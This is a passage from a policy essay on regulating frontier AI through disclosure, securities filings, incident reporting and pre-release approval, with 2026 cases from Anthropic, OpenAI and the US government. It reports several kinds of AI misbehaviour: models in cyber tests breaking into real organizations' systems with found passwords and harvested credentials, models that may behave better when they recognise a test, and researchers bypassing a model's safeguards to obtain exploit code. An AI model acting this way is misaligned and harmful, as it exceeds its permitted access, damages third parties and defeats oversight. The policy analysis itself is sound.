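Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil were more hopeful. In a 2006 paper with Elena Fagotto, they examined eight American disclosure systems and argued that such rules work when the information becomes part of the routine decisions of both the people who use it and the companies that disclose it. For example, investors check a company's accounts before they buy, so managers think about the accounts before they act. In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil added other conditions. People must be able to agree on what to measure, readers must be willing and able to act on the information, and companies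 must be able to reduce the harm. It must also be acceptable for some companies to improve a lot and others hardly at all.

The successful programs meet most of these conditions, and they also had a government that could do something if companies ignored the figures.

| Program | What companies report | Who can respond | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking-water reports | Violations of legal limits | Voters, and the suppliers' own managers | Enforce the limits |
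| Mine-safety filings | Citations and injuries | Investors | Fine owners and order miners out |
| Greenhouse-gas reports | Tons emitted at each site | Managers of similar sites | Pass laws to limit emissions |
| Fracking disclosure | Operations at each well | Local media and campaigners | Enforce rules on wells and spills |
| California's SB 53 | Tests and safeguards of the developer's choice | Business customers, researchers and legislators | Fine large developers that break their own frameworks or mislead the public |

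AI developers can reduce the harm, and some of the people who read their disclosures have influence. A developer that learns its filter is worse than its rivals' might fix it without any public outcry, just as the factory managers in Tomar's study cut emissions after comparing theirs with those of other factories. But those managers could compare emissions in tons, and SB 53 doesn't give developers information that is as easy to compare.

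The condition about uneven results is a more serious obstacle. If disclosure leads most restaurants to clean their kitchens but a few do nothing, the public is still better off and the remaining harm is limited. With a catastrophic risk, one careless developer could do more damage than all the others prevent. Cutting the total risk by a third, as the water reports cut violations, would still be valuable. But many people would not accept the remaining two-thirds if the government could reduce it further at a reasonable cost.

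### When there is nothing to count

Suppose one developer's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a rival's have a 1 in 10,000 chance. After ten years, there is about a 99 percent chance that neither has caused one and their records look identical, although the first developer's models are ten times as dangerous. By contrast, a water supplier that breaks the rules once every two years on average has less than a 1 percent chance of a clean record over the same period. An AI developer would need almost 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that its yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000.

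The Toxics Release Inventory has this problem too, despite its origins. It measures what factories release in a normal year, and a plant with very low routine emissions could still have a tank that might poison a town. Congress tried to address this in 1990 by requiring chemical plants to estimate what their worst accident could do to people nearby. When the estimates were due in 1999, officials feared that terrorists would use them to choose targets, and Congress restricted public access. People can still read them in federal reading rooms, under tight limits. An AI developer's account of how its safeguards might fail would raise the same concern.

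Regulators could instead count smaller events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as an AI agent getting onto the internet without permission. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a system for reporting harmful events once models are in use, partly to show officials where existing law falls short. Under SB 53, the published summaries of incident reports will not name developers, so nobody outside government will be able to use the reports to compare them.

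Small events are useful only if they predict large ones. At Upper Big Branch, hundreds of citations came before the explosion. At BP's Texas City refinery, an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents. But a drop in slips and falls was little evidence that an explosion was less likely. Nobody yet knows which kinds of AI incident predict major accidents.

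Publishing the counts by company could also reward the wrong developers. A developer that watches its agents closely will find more unauthorised connections than one that hardly looks, so it will appear more dangerous. Outside testers could avoid this by running the same attacks against every developer's safeguards, much as Bonetti and colleagues took their own measurements of the rivers instead of relying on the drillers' reports. Readers could then compare the safeguards fairly, although the scores would cover only the kinds of attack the testers had thought of.

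## What has the 1933 Act made AI developers tell investors?

A frontier developer that sells shares to the public has to comply with the Securities Act as well as any AI laws. Anthropic began doing so in 2026. In its filings, it disclosed one important fact about the speed of its research that it does not seem to have announced elsewhere. Much of what else it told investors about safety was already public, and none of the warnings in the filings required it to make its models safer.

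### Anthropic's registration statement

On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It made the statement public on October 26. Fifteen days later, it began its roadshow, a round of presentations to investors, and announced proposed terms of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). At the top price, the sale would raise about $64 billion.

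The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes a standing version of Baldwin Bane's "delaying amendment" and a notice that the SEC has not "approved or disapproved" the shares. Anthropic had just made a quarterly operating loss of $567 million, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), but the SEC did not have to decide whether $78 a share was a sensible price or whether the company's models were safe.

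A registration statement must include "risk factors", the main things that could make the shares a bad investment. Anthropic's take up 93 of 335 pages, by the count of Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Many are ordinary worries about competitors, staff and regulation. These are not:

- People inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".
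- Models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, a passage quoted by Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.
- The company's safeguards against misuse "are incomplete" and people have already got round them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).
- After a catastrophe, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover the harm. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picked this out as a sign of how large the costs could be.
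- Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

The break-ins were already public by October. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) had reported three of them on July 30. Anthropic found them by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The models were supposed to be doing a standard hacking exercise but compromised three real organizations. Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that its search had missed, according to KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

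So these incidents were already known, but the Act made Anthropic describe them again in a document that buyers can sue over. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

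### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, went public in June. Its risk factors filled about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of its prospectus, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). SpaceX warned investors about AI, including the risk that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its Grok chatbot could lead to lawsuits over explicit or abusive content.

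The difference in length is weak evidence about which company is more candid. AI is Anthropic's whole business, while SpaceX also launches rockets. Prospectuses may also have grown longer in general. Mills counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk factors, compared with 15,600 for Meta, which went public in 2012. The next longest, at 50,400 words, came from a quantum computing company, whose technology is not seen as a threat to civilization. Still, SpaceX and Anthropic both sell frontier models and had to apply the same legal test, yet they described the danger very differently. The Act prescribes how a company must present its profits but sets no form for describing a model's risks.

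OpenAI does not appear to have published a registration statement. In September, two law firms were already working on a listing for the company, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. OpenAI could have a draft under confidential review for months, as Anthropic did.

### Why the warnings run to 93 pages

A company has to disclose material facts. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the two Supreme Court decisions that define "material." A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important. When an event may never happen, the courts weigh its probability against how much it would matter.

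An unlikely catastrophe can therefore be material if it is bad enough. Anthropic would also have had trouble arguing that the risk of AI destroying humanity was too remote to mention, since Nolan notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance at 10 to 25 percent.

Section 11 gives the company a strong reason to leave nothing out. If a material falsehood or omission in the registration statement made the shares worthless, people who had bought all 825 million at $78 could claim up to $64 billion. They could sue the directors and the 22 underwriters as well as Anthropic. SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation for a false statement in a safety document. The sums are not strictly comparable, because the first is a theoretical limit on compensation and the second is a fine, but lawyers still have more reason to check the registration statement than the safety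 document.

According to the website The State of AI, talking about existential risk had done Anthropic little harm for five years and had helped it look more responsible than its rivals, but in a prospectus the same talk becomes a legal statement about what management believes could go wrong.

Warnings also protect the company. Suppose Tarn, the imaginary developer with the 99 percent filter, sells shares and writes in its prospectus that people may get round the filter. If someone does and the shares fall, buyers will struggle to argue that Tarn hid the risk. Courts have long held that specific warnings can protect a company from liability for an optimistic forecast. A 1995 law gives similar protection for forecasts, but not in initial public offerings. A company could lose billions by omitting a warning that would have cost almost nothing to write.

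The protection is weaker if what the company warns about has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with a lawsuit alleging that Google's parent, Alphabet, had told them its risks had not materially changed when it already knew about a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network. A company that writes "people may get round our filter" when someone did so last month can mislead investors even though the sentence is literally true. This probably explains some of the awkward phrasing in Anthropic's filing, which says safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

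These incentives produce honest documents that few people will finish. At 250 words a minute, Anthropic's risk factors take more than four and a half hours to read, and their order and length don't show which dangers worry the company most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and thought it played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. In the key sentence, Anthropic reports that others have raised concerns but doesn't give its own view of how likely an existential catastrophe is.

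### The paragraph that changed

The most informative passage was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the three versions that Anthropic filed in 15 days. The threshold in the last column comes from Anthropic's safety policy, and the company meets it if AI roughly doubles the pace of progress.

| Date filed | Could Anthropic spot an acceleration in time? | Had it met the threshold? |
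|---|---|---|
| October 26 | It might notice only afterwards | No warning that it was close |
| November 2 | It had failed to notice in time in the past | It might "imminently meet" it |
| November 10 | Same as November 2 | Yes, based on expected future models and overall progress |

Zinner found no separate announcement of the November 10 decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company's system card for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated one day earlier. In it, the company wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the system card and the filing can both be right, since the card covers a single model and the filing covers where the company's research is heading. But someone who read only the system card would have missed the more important news in the filing.

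This is the best evidence so far that securities law can bring out facts about AI safety. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to announce the decision, because the automation of AI research is not among the catastrophic risks the law covers. It is less certain that the 1933 Act prompted the disclosure. On November 5, between the two amendments, METR published its finding that the August report had understated the acceleration, and that may have influenced Anthropic more than any fear of being sued. The SEC normally publishes its staff's comment letters some time after an offering, so the letters may eventually show whether the staff asked about the passage.

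Anthropic still gave investors a conclusion without the evidence for it. It did not tell them which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. By contrast, if Calder told buyers that its profits had doubled, it would have to include the accounts.

### Loss to investors and harm to the public

In the risk factors Ortutay quotes, Anthropic describes a danger to the world and then explains that it "could adversely affect our business". A prospectus is supposed to do this, since its readers are deciding whether to buy shares. But it means that how serious a danger appears in the filing depends on how much shareholders could lose.

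Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance this year that an Anthropic model causes a disaster that makes the company's shares worthless. On a $78 share, that is an expected loss of 7.8 cents. If there is also a 10 percent chance that a large customer leaves and the shares lose 5 percent of their value, the expected loss from that is 39 cents, so a sensible investor would worry five times as much about the customer. If the disaster were ten times deadlier, the expected loss from it would still be 7.8 cents, because a share's value cannot fall below zero.

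Extinction is an even stranger risk to disclose to shareholders, because selling the shares would not make an investor who believes the warning any safer.

A warning also does not commit the company to any safety measure. If Tarn tells investors that its models may become more capable than its safeguards can handle, and a year later releases such a model, it has not violated the 1933 Act. Tarn may even have a stronger defence because it told buyers this could happen. SB 53 at least requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

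Anthropic's draft filing from September left out some facts that would help outsiders judge how hard the company is trying on safety. It did not reveal what Anthropic spends on safety research, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Anthropic had said separately that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety in one sample week in July. In the draft, it called safety work "resource-intensive", said the returns were unclear, and described frequent new releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. An investor could reasonably conclude from all this that the company should spend less on safety. Anthropic argued in the draft that the market will reward trustworthy AI. That may be true of the reliability that customers notice, but it is harder to believe of protections for people who aren't customers.

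Anthropic's legal form partly offsets that pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust with no financial stake will generally choose most of the board, and the founders' special share will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Shareholders will find it hard to stop safety spending and just as hard to increase it. Under Delaware law, a hospital harmed by the company's conduct cannot sue to enforce the directors' duty to consider the hospital's interests.

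### How investors reacted

No published account shows investors valuing Anthropic lower because of its safety warnings. The IPO price range valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion, well below the $2 trillion some people had suggested weeks earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*), but AI shares in general were falling at the time. Anthropic also filed its decision about the research threshold on the day it launched the roadshow, so it is hard to tell what buyers thought of that news on its own.

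Investors did respond to financial news. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that Anthropic's value fell about 4 percent when its third-quarter revenue came out. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted the filing to show how much computing capacity the company had secured for 2027 and 2028, and how a delay in some of it would affect the company's finances. The interviewer also asked about models going rogue, so the subject was not taboo. Companies that supply the AI chip industry, which presumably knew about the dangers, were lining up to buy about $26 billion of the shares, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

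That may be a rational response. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist whom Ortutay interviewed, praised American markets for making companies disclose their risks so that people can decide whether to take part. The Act worked as Congress intended if buyers understood the risk to their money and accepted it.

### Reporting AI incidents to the SEC

A securities offering happens once, but AI models change every few months, so Strauss and colleagues want to use the reports that public companies must keep filing after the offering. Their template is a 2023 SEC rule on cyberattacks, which gives a company four business days to disclose a material attack by filing Form 8-K, the form for urgent news. The company must also explain in its annual report how it manages such risks.

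Strauss and colleagues would add a similar item for AI incidents, such as systematic model failures, major outages, errors that a company must correct for many customers, and the loss of another company's model that it relies on. They would also require a yearly account of how the company governs its AI, and they want the SEC to punish false claims about it.

Strauss and colleagues make a good case that current reports are thin. They collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI from 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all were about business deals and financial results. Companies mention AI more often among the risks in their annual reports, but mostly in boilerplate. Strauss and colleagues believe that the cyberattack rule, backed by strong enforcement, has made reports faster and easier to compare.

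Such a rule would have a clear advantage over SB 53, because an 8-K is public at once and names the company, while California's yearly incident summaries will not name developers. If a developer judged a new kind of attack to be material, a hospital could learn within days which model had been used in it.

That condition is the main weakness. Suppose the four break-ins by Anthropic's models had cost the victims $20 million and Anthropic had repaid it all. That would be about 0.1 percent of the $17 billion in revenue that Rijo reports for its third quarter, but twice what Calder hoped to raise from its share sale. Small sums can still be material if they reveal a larger problem, as a model's escape from its test environment might well do. But the richer a developer becomes, the easier it is to argue that harm to a few outsiders does not matter to its shareholders, and near misses would be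 even easier to leave out.

Strauss and colleagues prefer to test for effects on a company's operations, customers and finances, rather than for what they call abstract capabilities, because courts and investors already understand such effects. This makes the proposal practical for failures that customers notice. It is much less suited to a model that could help someone make a pathogen but has not yet done so.

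Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would also not cover private companies. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, neither company was public, so neither would have had to file anything. Strauss and colleagues blame a 2012 law, the JOBS Act, which raised the number of shareholders a company could have before it had to register with the SEC. The limit went from 500 to 2,000, or 500 who are not accredited investors. Employees who receive shares as pay no longer count, and an investment vehicle counts as one shareholder however many people put money into it.

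Suppose a developer has 400 direct investors, all accredited, three investment vehicles with 500 people in each, and 2,500 employees who received shares as pay. About 4,400 people have a stake in the company, but only 403 shareholders count toward the limit. Under the old rule, the employees would have counted too, and the company would have had to register.

Strauss and colleagues want to reverse the 2012 changes. Part of that is already unnecessary because SpaceX and Anthropic are now listed, and Google and Meta have filed reports for years. Restoring the old limit might bring in OpenAI as well. It would not affect a developer with a few very rich owners, however dangerous its models were.

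## What would approval before release add, and what would it cost?

American law once treated new drugs much as it treats new securities. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 let a company start selling a new drug 60 days after filing an application, unless officials objected. Congress reversed that rule in 1962, and a company now has to wait for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve the drug, while the Securities Act has kept its 20-day wait.

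### How drugs came to need permission

The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, dealt largely with labels and purity. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that the law let officials inspect drugs and remove them after they went on sale, but not block them beforehand. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as "Elixir Sulfanilamide", which killed more than 100 people. No law had required the company to test it for safety, and the FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that they contained alcohol.

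Congress responded with the 1938 Act.

| Law | What the company must show | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Securities Act of 1933 | The truth about the security | The sale can start after 20 days |
| Drug law of 1938 | That tests show the drug is safe | The sale can start after 60 days |
| Drug law since 1962 | That the drug is safe and works | The company has to wait |

The 1938 law took its timetable from the Securities Act, but not the principle that a company may sell once it has disclosed the risks. Calder, the imaginary company with the five-dollar shares, can sell them after admitting that it may soon fail, whereas officials could refuse a drug under the 1938 law if its maker admitted that it was deadly.

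In practice the 60 days could be extended, as the 20 days had been. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence thin and kept asking for more, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. Baldwin Bane's staff had done much the same with securities in 1933. The company withdrew its application in March 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to thousands of babies born with malformed limbs. But it had already given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors, calling this research, and at least 17 affected children were born in the United States.

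The 1962 amendments required explicit approval before a drug could be sold, and proof that the drug works. They also gave the FDA more control over trials on people, because its power to block sales had not stopped the distribution of samples. Requiring approval matters most when the agency is short of staff, because an unread application now delays a drug that could have been lawfully sold by default under the 1938 rule.

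### Why securities did not follow

Scholars give several reasons why drugs came to require approval before sale while federal securities law required only disclosure. One is that officials learned to test drugs. Carpenter and Ezell trace the FDA's powers to particular crises combined with advances in pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials. Profit forecasting did not advance in a similar way. Douglas and Bates thought in 1933 that no official could do it, and state merit review did little to change that view.

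Another reason is that patients learn little from using a drug. Many would have recovered anyway, so even a satisfied patient may not know whether the pills worked. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni called qualities that buyers cannot judge even after a purchase "credence" qualities. A shareholder, by contrast, finds out what a share was worth, and can spread the risk over fifty companies. Patients also want broadly the same thing from a drug, which was one of the conditions under which Hilke thought minimum standards could help.

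Eric Posner, a law professor, and Glen Weyl, an economist, proposed in 2013 that a federal agency approve new financial products before anyone could sell them, partly because complicated derivatives had damaged the wider economy in 2008.

Most of these reasons favour treating a dangerous AI model like a drug. The harm may be irreversible, and people broadly agree that they do not want it. Thalidomide's worst victims had not chosen to take it, just as a hospital attacked with an AI model would not have chosen the risk. The reason about testing fits badly. Officials could take over drug approval because a science of drug trials was developing at the same time, and AI has nothing as reliable yet.

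### What a veto makes a company find out

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as the combined power to make a company test its product and to decide from the results whether the company may go further. Either power is much weaker alone, because a company has little reason to test thoroughly if nothing depends on the results, and a regulator without evidence has to guess when to use its veto.

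The combination produces evidence because the regulator normally sets a higher standard than the company would. Suppose Tarn, the imaginary developer with the 99 percent filter, is 90 percent sure that no reusable wording gets past it. That is enough for Tarn, because it would bear little of the harm if it were wrong. Tarn could hire an outside team to attack the filter, and any such team would have a 50 percent chance of finding a flaw if one exists.

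Without a veto, Tarn hires nobody and releases the model. Under SB 53 it would truthfully report that no outsider had tested the filter. If a regulator insisted on 99 percent confidence that the filter has no flaw, Tarn would have to hire four teams. One clean result raises confidence from 90 to 94.7 percent, a second to 97.3, a third to 98.6 and a fourth to 99.3. If the filter has a flaw, the chance that at least one of the four teams finds it is 15 in 16. The regulator may never need to refuse a release, because Tarn will usually have found and repaired the flaw first.

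Most of the cost of such a system also comes from the tests done before the decision. A drug company has a further reason to take these tests seriously, because it earns most from its newest products and will need the same agency's approval for the next one. This reason would be even stronger for AI developers, which release models every few months. They might also become reluctant to criticize the agency in public.

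The calculation about Tarn assumes that the regulator sees every test. A drug trial is hard to hide because it needs patients, doctors and hospitals, but a developer can attack its own filter on its own computers. If the developer secretly hired eight teams and the filter was flawed, about four would find nothing, and the developer could submit only those four results.

Carpenter and Ezell identify other ways in which AI fits the theory badly. A drug is a particular molecule, but customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have decades of data on it, while nobody has a comparable list of the harms a new model might cause. A laboratory that is abroad or hides its work may escape the rules altogether, although large training runs use so much computing power that the companies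 supplying it might notice.

These are reasons to doubt that approval would work well now, but Carpenter and Ezell do not call it impossible. They suggest that lighter rules, such as incident reporting, could teach regulators what to measure, as happened with drugs over most of a century. They also acknowledge that waiting is risky, because the worst outcomes may leave no chance to learn from them.

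### What waiting has cost in medicine

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attack on the 1962 amendments in 1973. The number of new drugs had dropped from about 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman estimated how many would have appeared without the law, given the size of the market, and attributed the whole shortfall to it. He also found little evidence that the drugs approved after the law were better. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

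Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had peaked in 1959, three years before the law. In 1978, Henry Grabowski and two colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Much of the American decline therefore probably had other causes, such as researchers running out of easy discoveries, but American regulation still seems to have made new drugs considerably more expensive to develop.

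Later evidence suggests that an agency's budget matters as much as its veto. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and decisions became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs that the FDA approved under the faster system and later withdrew for safety reasons. But Carpenter and two co-authors found that drugs approved just before the FDA's deadlines were more likely to run into safety problems later.

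Delaying an AI model should usually do less harm than delaying the first treatment for a fatal disease. Customers who wait a month for Tarn's new model can still use the old one, so they lose only a month of the improvement. The exception is a model that people need for defence. If a model can find flaws in a hospital's software, delaying it by a month leaves the hospital exposed for longer to attackers who use other tools.

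### When is an imperfect review worth having?

Suppose developers want to release 100 models, and two are dangerous. Suppose also that a review catches 80 percent of dangerous models but wrongly blocks 10 percent of safe ones. On average, it stops 1.6 dangerous releases and 9.8 safe ones. About six of every seven models it blocks are safe, so the regulator will look incompetent.

The review may still do more good than harm. If each wrongly blocked release costs society $1 billion, the 9.8 wrongful blocks cost $9.8 billion. The review also stops 1.6 dangerous releases, so its benefits exceed that cost if those releases would have done more than about $6.1 billion in harm each, on average, or about six times the cost of a wrongful block.

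The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. The second column below includes dangerous models that developers repair because they expect a review.

| Assumption | Dangerous releases averted | Safe releases blocked | Harm per dangerous release needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.6 | 9.8 | $6.1 billion |
| Waiting also costs $50 million for each safe model that passes | 1.6 | 9.8 | $8.9 billion |
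| Developers repair one of the two dangerous models before the review | 1.8 | 9.9 | $5.5 billion |
| The review catches only 20 percent of dangerous models | 0.4 | 9.8 | $24.5 billion |
| Only one model in 1,000 is dangerous | 0.08 | 9.99 | $125 billion |

If each life is valued at $10 million, somewhat less than American agencies typically use, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would cost $1 trillion. A dangerous model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing such a disaster has an expected harm of $10 billion, which is enough to justify the review in the first three rows but not in the last two. People who disagree about AI licensing often disagree about which row is realistic, and nobody has the data to settle it.

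The fourth row is a serious possibility because some models behave better when they recognise a test. Carpenter and Ezell's theory predicts the third row, where the review does more good than in the first row even though only about one in thirteen of the models it blocks is dangerous. Developers who fear the regulator repair their own models, which leaves fewer dangerous ones for it to block.

All the rows use a fixed loss for a wrongful block, but most blocks would be temporary, and a month off the market causes a far smaller loss than a permanent ban. The American government blocked a frontier model for less than three weeks in June 2026, and the episode gives some idea of how a wrongful block might happen.

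### The order and the export controls of June 2026

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the White House worried about American competitiveness.

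Under Section 3(c) of the order, nobody may read that section as permission to set up a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The section therefore gives no agency a new power to license them, but it does not forbid an agency to use a power it already has, and Section 5 expressly preserves those powers. This is narrower than ruling out mandatory licensing, which is how people often describe the order.

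Ten days later the Commerce Department used one. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12 the department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreign employees of Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

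Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds, a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought both uses were new. The Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

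The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that eight other models, including a small one of Anthropic's own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration when given the same task. If that is right, switching off Fable 5 did not take this capability away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the department has not published evidence against it.

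On June 18, four House members from both parties wrote to the department to ask whether it had tested other developers' models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision or been required to.

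The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless coding requests, and this problem will continue after the shutdown.

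The government also put pressure on other developers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that it asked OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners at first. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC story, reported that officials had begun choosing which organizations could use new models. A White House official denied that the White House approved releases. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner pointed out that this left open, among other things, whether a developer in the scheme could share its models with foreign governments.

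The scheme reportedly leaves out American models with downloadable weights (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Nobody can reverse these releases, so the safety case for reviewing them beforehand is strongest. If developers do not know what evidence would satisfy officials, a veto gives them more reason to build relationships with influential people than to run better tests.

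### Should vetting be mandatory?

Supporters of a licensing law can argue that the government already controls releases and should do so by published rules. Sexton (2026) makes this case in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. A developer can walk away from a voluntary review, and the public can't judge whether a model is safe from a decision that depends on personal contacts. Sexton wants an independent evaluation of every frontier model, blocks on release that are temporary and reversible where possible, and early access for people who defend critical infrastructure.

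ControlAI, a campaign group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, would go much further. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a commission modelled partly on the SEC, with three kinds of licence:

- Developers would need one before training a model with more than 10^25 operations.
- Data centres would need one if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. A centre exactly at that limit would take about three years to train a model at the other threshold, so the rule would cover many sites well below the frontier.
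- Companies building products on a licensed model would need one, and would have to declare what they would use the model for and in which sectors. Products very similar to existing ones would get automatic approval.

The commission would also ban some systems outright, including any that surpass human intelligence in general tasks. It would then be deciding which technology should exist, a role that few supporters of product safety testing have endorsed.

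The training licence addresses a gap in simpler proposals, since a review at release would have missed the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face. Thalidomide also caused harm in America without ever going on sale there. But to grant a licence before training, officials would have to judge a model that does not exist yet. They could check the developer's security and testing plans, and would still need to review the model again once it was running.

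Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, argues against approval in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. He expects technical decisions to become political once a company needs permission. In May, when Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Department of War, he asked what would have happened if the government could also have held up all its new models. Events in June made his question more relevant. Sexton shares this worry but concludes that Congress should write the rules into law. A statute with published tests and a right of appeal would make favouritism harder, but it would also give a hostile administration a permanent office that every model must pass through.

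Castro illustrates the delay with safety reviews of new aircraft, which take five to nine years. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody proposes a review of that length for a model that will be obsolete within a year. The government's own figure of 30 days is more realistic. But opponents have a strong point about staffing, because a short review needs many skilled people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton calls for at least $100 million a year. Castro also wants more money for CAISI, but for voluntary testing.

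Capture by the industry is harder to measure than delay. ControlAI would let the regulator charge developers fees, as the FDA does, which would pay for expertise but make the agency depend on the companies it judges. Large developers would also find the paperwork easier than small ones would. Carpenter and colleagues found in 2010 that later drugs for a disease tended to wait longer for the FDA's decision than the first ones. This could arise even if officials don't favour established companies, because patients press hardest for a first treatment and officials can take longer over later ones.

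Foreign competition may be the most damaging objection to requiring approval. Castro argues that American licences would not bind developers abroad, whose weights anyone can download. Kimi K2.7's success at the Fable 5 task supports his argument, at least for modest abilities. The objection is weaker for abilities that only the leading American models have, because a review would delay everybody's access to them until foreign developers caught up. Defenders could use those months to repair software. Countries with looser rules also sometimes adopt stricter ones. Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe once had looser drug approval than the United States and moved towards the American standard.

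### China's filing system

China already requires something close to approval for AI services offered to its public. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require providers whose services could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, officials question the company, test the model themselves and often send the filing back for changes. A company cannot safely launch until its name appears on the regulator's list. Baidu opened its Ernie chatbot to the general public only at the end of August 2023, once it had clearance. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

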